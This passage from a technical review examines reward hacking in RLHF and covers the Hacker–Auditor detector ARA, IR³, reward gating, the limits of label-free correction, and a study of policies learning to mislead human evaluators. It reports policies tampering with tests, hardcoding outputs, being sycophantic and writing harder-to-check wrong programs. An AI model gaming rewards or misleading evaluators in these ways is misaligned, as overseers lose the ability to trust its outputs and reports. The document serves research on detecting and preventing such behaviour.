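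The reconstructed scores and the reward model used to train the policy agreed on about 86% of pairs. Beigi and colleagues tested the exploit score by measuring the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random exploit scores higher than a random ordinary response. The AUC was 0.91 for a synthetic reward, 0.88 for length and 0.86 for needless refusals. The reward score alone reached 0.68 to 0.72, and length alone reached 0.79 on length exploits. The paper's abstract reports a precision above 90%, but none of its tables include that figure. The average precision in the detection test was 0.78 to 0.84.

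IR³ still depends on labels because step 4 needs about 100 to 500 known exploits. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against exploits nobody anticipated. IR³ also examines a policy only after training, so it can guide a repair but can't prevent the first failure.

### The Hacker and the Auditor

ARA, also from Beigi and colleagues, trains a detector against a model that tries to fool it. The detector, called the Auditor, reads the frozen reward model's internal representation of a response and estimates the probability $A$ that the response is genuine. The Hacker starts as a copy of the SFT model and earns

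$$r(x,y) + 0.5 \log A(x,y)$$

minus a KL penalty. A response that the Auditor rates 0.9 loses 0.05, and one rated 0.1 loses 1.15. The Hacker therefore seeks responses that score highly and look genuine. Its outputs then supply the Auditor's negative examples.

Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may be good, so ARA needs a way to select the likely exploits. It uses an old comparison for the same prompt, with chosen response $y_w$, rejected response $y_l$ and the Hacker's response $y_h$:

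$$S = (1-C)\,G, \qquad G = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{r(x,y_h)-r(x,y_w)}{|r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)|}\right)$$

$G$ measures how far the Hacker's response outscores the chosen response, relative to the old gap. $C$ compares the direction from the rejected response to the chosen one with the direction from the rejected response to the Hacker's, both in the reward model's representation. It equals 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are perpendicular.

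Suppose the chosen, rejected and Hacker responses score 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0, so $G$ is 2. With $C$ at 0.3, the selection score is 1.4. With $C$ at 0.9, it falls to 0.2, because the Hacker's response resembles an exaggerated version of what people preferred. This rule could miss an exploit that takes a real preference too far, such as padding where people had preferred the longer answer. It could also select a response that is better in a new way.

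Most of the useful information comes from $G$. The code gaming rate was 21.7% with $G$ alone, 18.4% with the full score, and 27.9% when every Hacker output counted as an exploit. The Auditor also did not depend heavily on the preference direction. Its average AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79 on test responses chosen because that direction was misleading for them.

The Auditor's positive examples are chosen responses from the old comparisons, checked against task-specific measures of truth, so ARA still relies partly on labels. A developer without tests, reference answers or another trusted metric could not check these examples.

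After this contest, the Auditor stays fixed and controls the reward of a new policy:

$$r_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = r(x,y)\,A(x,y)^\gamma$$

The exponent γ was 3 for code and 2 for the other tasks. When γ is 2, a response with a score of 1.0 and an Auditor rating of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.81, while one with a score of 2.0 and a rating of 0.2 gets only 0.08. Scores must not be negative, because multiplying a score of −2 by 0.04 would raise it to −0.08. Scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model have no natural zero, so a developer has to choose a suitable scale first.

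### ARA compared with other defenses

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Code gaming means writing the expected outputs into the program or tampering with the tests, as classified by GPT-4. The solve rate is the share of problems whose first solution passed held-out tests. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees.

| Training method | Code gaming | Solve rate | Sycophancy | Average summary length (tokens) |
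|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 3.8% | 31.6% | 34.1% | 142 |
| PPO | 56.9% | 37.1% | 67.6% | 341 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 43.7% | 34.8% | 53.8% | 261 |
| Average of an ensemble | 40.6% | 36.5% | 49.8% | 219 |
| Adv-RM | 36.4% | 37.3% | 47.6% | 198 |
| InfoRM | 36.1% | 36.0% | 43.7% | 206 |
| Reward model retrained on Hacker data | 32.3% | 36.8% | 43.1% | 184 |
| ARA | 18.4% | 38.4% | 36.4% | 157 |

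ARA had the lowest exploitation rate on all three tasks without losing ability. The same held for Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Still, ARA's code gaming rate of 18.4% is almost five times the SFT model's.

The retrained reward model is the most informative comparison because it used the Hacker's own outputs. It did better than Adv-RM, so the Hacker seems to have found more relevant exploits than Adv-RM's attacker, at least on these tasks. ARA lowered code gaming by another 13.9 points. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to continuous monitoring rather than a one-time repair, but the Auditor and the retrained reward model are both frozen during policy training, so neither adapts to new exploits. A more likely explanation is that the gate removes most of a suspicious response's reward, while retraining only shifts the scores.

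Protection carried over best between similar exploits. An Auditor trained on sycophancy reduced average summary length from 347 tokens to 178, but reduced code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%. Exploits also carried over. Training the Hacker on code gaming raised its sycophancy, which the reward did not target, from 36.2% to 58.7%.

### The Auditor's reported accuracy

Beigi and colleagues compared 500 genuine responses with 500 exploits, all with reward scores above 0.85. The reward model's averages were nearly equal, at 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits. The Auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21, a wider gap than GPT-4's 0.78 and 0.34. The genuine responses came from the same source as the Auditor's positive examples, so part of the gap may reflect who wrote the text. But the Auditor can't have relied on authorship alone, because it also improved training in which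 the policy wrote every response.

For sycophancy, the Auditor wrongly flagged 6.8% of genuine responses and missed 8.6% of exploits. The paper also reports an AUC of 0.82 for the same task, but the two results can't come from the same test set. A detector that catches 91.4% of exploits with 6.8% false alarms must have an AUC of at least

$$(1-0.068)\times(1-0.086) = 0.85$$

The mismatch is larger for the other tasks. The error rates imply an AUC of at least 0.89 for both length and code, but the reported values are 0.79 for length and 0.84 for code. The error rates apply to high-scoring responses, but the paper doesn't identify the test set for the AUC. The lower, reported AUC may be the better guide to how the Auditor performs on a wider range of responses.

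### When exploits are rare

Even if the lower error rates hold, a flag's usefulness depends on how common exploits are. Late in training on the sycophancy task, about 26% of the policy's outputs fell in the region that ARA treats as exploitative. The table applies the same error rates to 1,000 outputs, of which either 26% or 2% are exploits.

| Exploits among 1,000 outputs | Exploits flagged | Genuine responses flagged | Share of flags that are right |
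|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | 238 | 50 | 83% |
| 20 | 18 | 67 | 22% |

The detector is equally good in both rows. When only 2% of responses are exploits, genuine responses outnumber them so heavily that even a small false positive rate produces most of the flags. Four out of five flags would be wrong early in training, when a developer would most like to catch a new exploit.

A stricter threshold can increase the share of flags that are correct. If it cut the false alarm rate to 0.5% but caught only half of the exploits, it would flag ten exploits and about five genuine responses, so about two thirds of the flags would be correct.

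### Gating, penalties and retraining

When a response is flagged, a developer can multiply its reward by a small number, subtract a penalty, or create a rejected example for the reward model. Suppose a genuine response scores 1.0 and an exploit scores 3.0, with Auditor ratings of 0.89 and 0.21. Gating multiplies each score by its rating raised to the power γ. With γ at 2, the scores fall to 0.79 and 0.13, so the genuine response now scores higher.

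A penalty on distance from the SFT model's responses has to be large enough to cancel an exploit's extra score. If a genuine response scores 1 at a distance of 1 and an exploit scores 3 at a distance of 5, a penalty of 0.3 per unit leaves them with 0.7 and 1.5, and the exploit still wins. A penalty of 0.6 per unit leaves them with 0.4 and 0, and the genuine response wins. The penalty also lowers the reward for every genuine response that differs from the SFT model's. In the 2025 InfoRM experiments with Llama 2 7B, adding a distance penalty won 39% of comparisons and lost 16% on prompts about harmlessness, where exploits were common. On prompts about helpfulness, where Miao and colleagues found little exploitation left, it won 28% and lost 24%.

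False alarms do the least lasting harm with gating, because a genuine response loses some reward in one update and a similar response may pass the next time. However, when Beigi and colleagues made the gate too strong by raising γ beyond its best value, the policy became less useful even as exploitation kept falling.

If a developer retrains the reward model with every flagged response marked as rejected, each false alarm becomes a wrong label. If 2% of outputs are exploits, nearly 800 of every 1,000 flagged responses would not be exploits, and retraining on them would teach the reward model to penalize good answers. Adv-RM largely avoids this problem because nearly all of its attacker's responses are bad. A developer who flags ordinary policy outputs would need a much stricter threshold or a human check.

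When the labels are right, retraining improves the reward model itself, unlike gating and penalties, so it can be used later to choose responses or train another policy without the detector. Policies trained against a detector can also learn to evade it, and Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a detector's accuracy before training poorly predicts its success during training.

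## Which reward errors can no label-free method repair?

These methods use only old labels, unlabeled outputs and the models themselves, and some reward errors can't be detected from any of these. If two accounts of what people want fit that evidence equally well, a method that adopts one will be wrong if the other is true. Annotators' mistakes are the most important case, because the labels containing them are usually the only record of what people prefer.

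Label-free methods can still succeed when they add an assumption that happens to be true. Testing that assumption requires outside information, such as careful labels or a check on final answers. A few hundred careful labels can be enough to tell whether a reward model no longer predicts its annotators' judgments or has learned to reproduce their mistakes.

### Two gold rewards that fit the same data

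Suppose the policy has started to end its answers with a question to the user, which no labeled response ever did. Under gold reward A, people like the habit. Under gold reward B, they find it annoying. A and B agree on every labeled pair. No label-free method can tell which one is correct:

1. The old labels look the same under A and B, because the two rewards agree on all of those pairs.
2. The unlabeled samples look the same too. The policy trained on the reward model's scores, which came from the old labels, so the true answer never influenced what it wrote.
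3. A method's result depends only on these inputs and perhaps on some random choices. It therefore favors the closing question with the same probability, $p$, in both cases.
4. The method is right with probability $p$ if A is true and $1-p$ if B is true.

Any method's accuracy on such pairs, averaged over A and B, is one half, however many unlabeled samples it uses. If such pairs make up 30% of the policy's pairs and the reward model ranks 80% of the rest correctly, always favoring the response with the closing question gives a gold agreement of 86% under A and 56% under B. Choosing at random on these pairs gives 71% under both, which is the most any method can guarantee.

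A developer may have good reasons to think B more plausible, and a language model trained on a lot of human writing may correctly predict that people dislike the habit. But that prediction is extra information that neither the old labels nor the policy's samples can confirm.

### The term missing from DIAL's bound

The theory of domain adaptation has a term for this problem. In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound for a classifier $h$ that trains on one distribution and is then used on another:

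$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \le \epsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(\text{old},\text{new}) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h'}\big[\epsilon_{\text{old}}(h') + \epsilon_{\text{new}}(h')\big]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is an error rate, and $d$ measures how much the rate at which two available classifiers disagree can differ between the two distributions. The joint error, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that a single available classifier could reach on both. A researcher can estimate $\epsilon_{\text{old}}$ and $d$ without new labels, but not $\lambda$, because it includes the error on the new distribution.

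The bound in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* has no such term because its proof assumes that nearby texts have the same order of preference.

The missing term would have mattered in the earlier example, where people preferred the response further along the line in the old pair but not in the new one. A reward model that adds or subtracts a fixed amount per unit of distance must get one pair right and the other wrong. Its two error rates add up to 1, so $\lambda$ is 1 and Ben-David's bound allows any error rate. If more flexible reward models were available, one could rank both pairs correctly, and $\lambda$ would be zero. But two of the available models would then agree on the old pair and disagree on the new one, so $d$ would reach its maximum and the bound would again allow any error rate.

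### Low average error and high regret

A reward model can also be very accurate on the old distribution and still lead to a bad policy. In 2024, Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved that a sufficiently small expected error guarantees low regret, which is the amount of true reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. However, for any fixed error above zero, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret. Similar problems remain when a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point.

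Suppose one in 10,000 SFT responses contains an exploit. Ordinary responses have a true reward of 0 and score 0, while the exploit has a true reward of −2 and scores 10. The average error is only 0.0012, and a random test set of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of containing no exploit. With a KL penalty coefficient of 1, the best policy under these scores multiplies the exploit's odds by e^10, or about 22,000. The exploit then makes up 69% of responses, and the average true reward falls from about 0 to −1.4.

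### When annotators favor agreement

In the examples so far, the labeled data contained too little about some new response. Genuine reward errors don't need new responses. Suppose a user believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks how wide it is. One response agrees and gives the width. The other gives the width and corrects the belief. The correction is better by 0.4, but annotators' liking for agreement is worth 1.2 to the other response. The probability that they choose agreement is

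$$\sigma(-0.4 + 1.2) = \sigma(0.8) = 69\%$$

Unbiased annotators would produce the same labels if the agreeing response really were better by 0.8. The labels depend only on the sum of quality and bias, so collecting more of them only measures that sum more precisely.

The main label-free methods all leave the error in place:

- Reweighting changes how much each pair counts, but Ackermann and colleagues' weight contains no label probability. With a weight of 20, a split of 69 to 31 becomes 1,380 to 620, which is still 69%. If the policy has begun to agree more often, such pairs gain influence, and a limited reward model may fit the bias even more closely.
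- Self-training marks the agreeing response as the winner every time, so a 69% preference becomes a certain one.
- Two reward models trained on these labels both learn a gap of about 0.8. They hardly disagree, so a disagreement penalty has little effect and Adv-RM's attacker has no incentive to search there.
- Reference answers may contain the bias. If the developer uses the responses that annotators chose, 69% of the references agree with the user. For a policy that agrees 30% of the time, the formula for reference pairs then gives agreement a lead of 1.65.

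Training on such a reward can turn a small bias in the labels into a large one in the policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes this effect. By its formula, training with a KL coefficient of 1 raises the share of agreeing responses in this example from 30% to 49%, while the true reward would have lowered it to 22%. With a coefficient of 0.25, the shares are 91% and 8%.

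Their theorems also show that, under weak optimization, agreement with false beliefs becomes more common whenever agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can have the same effect, even if agreeing responses score lower on average. The size of the increase also depends on the starting policy. If it had agreed only 1% of the time, the same reward with a coefficient of 1 would have raised that share to just 2.2%. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such score gaps were common and changed the policy's behavior in every configuration they tried.

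### Measured bias in human judgments

Human preference data contains biases of this kind. AlpacaFarm's annotators tended to prefer longer answers and lists. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analyzed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views.

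Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose another source of bias, the annotator's state of mind during long or distressing work. Suppose rested annotators choose the more soothing of two answers half the time and strained ones choose it 80% of the time. If half the labels come from strained annotators, the reward model learns a 65% preference for soothing answers. Checking agreement between annotators would not expose the problem if they all work under the same conditions. The hypothesis comes with a plan for testing it, but nobody has yet measured how large the effect is.

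In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of whether policies learn to exploit human judgment. They trained policies to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, two tasks with known correct answers. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, without knowing whether the model that wrote it had been through RLHF.

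| Task and reward used in training | Change in human approval | Evaluations that were wrong | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

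Correctness barely changed. The programming reward imitated the evaluators, who had relied on a few simple tests in a pilot study. After training, wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

However, the size of these effects is in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that the training setup cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models did not receive the stories. The setup also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

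They repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer policy that could read the full story, and a reward model that could read it too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the policy no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they used the newer policy but cut the story as before, accuracy stayed near chance, although the reward hacking still disappeared. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the programming experiment, and they don't dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

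The original results are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF teaches a policy to mislead people, but they are better evidence of what happens when a judge lacks the information it needs. A reward model that sees a question and an argument but no story is in the same position as a method choosing between gold rewards A and B, because its input is the same whether the story makes the argument true or false. Giving the reward model the story supplied the missing information, which adaptation could not have done.

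### What each method assumes

Label-free methods can still work, because a developer can often rule out one of the two gold rewards in the identification argument. Hardly anyone prefers gibberish, so Adv-RM can safely label it as rejected. A Korean translation usually keeps the quality of the English original, so DIAL can transfer preferences between the two languages. Both methods replace the missing labels with an assumption, and their results are only as reliable as that assumption.

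| Method family | What it assumes | What remains if that is false |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | The old labels are right and cover the new behavior | Annotator bias, and exploits missing from the old data |
| Matching old and new embeddings | Texts with similar embeddings have the same order of preference | Reversed rankings on new texts |
| Multi-view learning | What two answers share is enough to judge them | Quality differences that the model has learned to ignore |
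| Self-labeling | Confident rankings or common answers are usually right | Confident biases and common mistakes |
| Edited responses | The developer knows how each edit affects quality | Exploits that no edit targets, and wrong labels for some edits |
| Disagreement between reward models | The models make different mistakes, and responses they disagree on are bad | Shared mistakes, and low scores for good but unusual answers |
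| Reference answers | The references are better than the policy's answers | Faults in the references, and penalties for improvements on them |
| Exploit detectors | Exploits look different from trusted responses inside the models | Exploits that look ordinary, and false alarms on new kinds of good answer |

An assumption can even counter annotator bias if it correctly identifies the habit behind the bias. Shapira and colleagues show that the smallest reward change that stops agreement from increasing is a penalty on agreeing responses. In the Great Wall example, with a KL coefficient of 1, subtracting 0.8 returns the policy to its original 30%. This correction needs no new preference labels, only a way to recognize agreement. However, it leaves the policy above the 22% that unbiased labels would have produced. If the penalty also applies when users are right, it will discourage correct answers.

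### What outside information costs and buys

A few new human labels can settle a question like the one about closing questions, provided their errors are random. Suppose each label is right 65% of the time, about as often as a single AlpacaFarm annotator agreed with the majority of three others. The majority of 25 labels is right 94% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right more than 99.9% of the time. At 25 cents a label, 101 labels cost about $25.

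Taking the majority of many labels fails when annotators share a bias. If 69% of them prefer the response that agrees with the user, the majority of 101 labels will almost certainly favor it. Better labels then require more time, expertise or evidence. For instance, Wen and colleagues' correct answers for the story questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

Written critiques provide more information than a choice between two responses, and a developer can reuse them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a generative reward model that earns extra reward in training when its choice is correct and its critique makes the same main points as a person's critique of the same pair. Few datasets include human critiques, so a second model predicts the extra reward for pairs without one. The team calls this second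 model MetaRM, but it is unrelated to Dou and colleagues' method of the same name.

At each step, MetaRM first trains on the reward model's latest critiques of the pairs that have human critiques, and then scores its critiques of the other pairs. These updates kept MetaRM's accuracy high, whereas without them it gradually fell as the reward model's critiques changed. Nobody has to write new critiques during training, because a person's critique of two fixed responses remains valid.

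The method lengthened each training step by 26% for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 17% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's accuracy on seven benchmarks averaged 63.4%, compared with 61.6% without critiques. The paper reports 64.8% for the full method, but its seven scores don't average to that. Policies trained with the critique-based reward model won 52% of comparisons against policies trained without critiques and lost 39%. Using the human critiques only for the pairs that had them, with no predictions for the rest, did worse than using no critiques.

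This suggests that a fixed set of human judgments can keep a scoring model up to date. But the outputs that changed during training were the reward model's own critiques, not a policy's answers, and every pair still had a preference label.

Verifiers can supply new labels continuously. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced IPVRM, a reward model that estimates from a partial solution whether the final answer will be right. Every partial version of a solution is labeled with the verifier's result for the finished one. The chance of success from a given point changes as the policy changes, so IPVRM keeps training on solutions from the current policy. If 90% of the answers to a problem are right, each right answer gets a weight of 0.1 and each wrong one 0.9, so the two groups have equal influence.

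Adding IPVRM to the verifier's reward raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.5% to 36.3%. Accuracy reached 37.7% when training also adjusted likely words that the policy had not sampled. IPVRM was better than an earlier model of the same type at finding wrong steps (F1 score of 45.6 versus 42.2), but hardly better at picking the best of several solutions. Where answers can be checked, a verifier can also correct annotators' biases.

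A stronger AI judge can assess open-ended answers cheaply, but it helps only if it has information the annotators lacked or detects something they missed. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a reward learned from an AI judge inherits the judge's blind spots and biases. A judge trained on human preferences may favor agreement as much as the annotators did. Giving it source documents, a search tool or the ability to run code would probably help more than choosing a larger model.

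### A test that separates the two kinds of error

Wen and colleagues distinguish the true reward, the judgments of people with limited time, and the score of a model trained on those judgments. A developer can use the same distinction to find out where an error comes from:

1. For the same prompts, take 200 pairs of SFT responses that the reward model did not train on and 200 pairs of current policy samples.
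2. Collect ordinary labels for all 400 pairs, with the original instructions and time limits. Don't tell annotators which model wrote which response.
3. Collect careful labels for the same pairs from experts who have access to sources and as much time as they need.
4. Measure how often the reward model agrees with the ordinary labels, and how often the ordinary labels agree with the careful ones.

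The table gives invented results for three situations. Each cell shows agreement on the SFT pairs, then on the policy pairs.

| Situation | Reward model and ordinary labels | Ordinary and careful labels |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | 72% / 58% | 85% / 84% |
| Annotator bias from the start | 72% / 71% | 65% / 64% |
| Policy has learned to mislead annotators | 72% / 71% | 85% / 65% |

Under distribution shift, the reward model no longer predicts what annotators would choose. A label-free update may help, and new ordinary labels would too. In the other two situations, the reward model still predicts annotators' choices well, but the annotators are wrong. Collecting more labels in the ordinary way would repeat their mistakes, so the developer needs more carefully made labels, a verifier or better tools for the annotators.

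With 200 SFT pairs and 200 policy pairs, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 9 points, which is small enough to detect the drop from 72% to 58%. At AlpacaFarm's rate, the 400 ordinary labels would cost $100, and the careful labels would be the main expense.

Agreement can also fall for a harmless reason. As a policy improves, its responses may become so similar in quality that even experts struggle to rank them. The experts should therefore mark near-ties, and the developer should compare SFT and policy pairs with similar gaps in quality. It also helps to check whether the ordinary labels' mistakes repeatedly favor the longer, more confident or more agreeable response. That would suggest a bias, since random mistakes would fall evenly on both sides.

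Wen and colleagues' programming experiment is a real example of the last situation in the table. Evaluators' verdicts matched the full set of tests for 69% of programs before RLHF and 54% after, although the shortened prompts may have exaggerated the drop.
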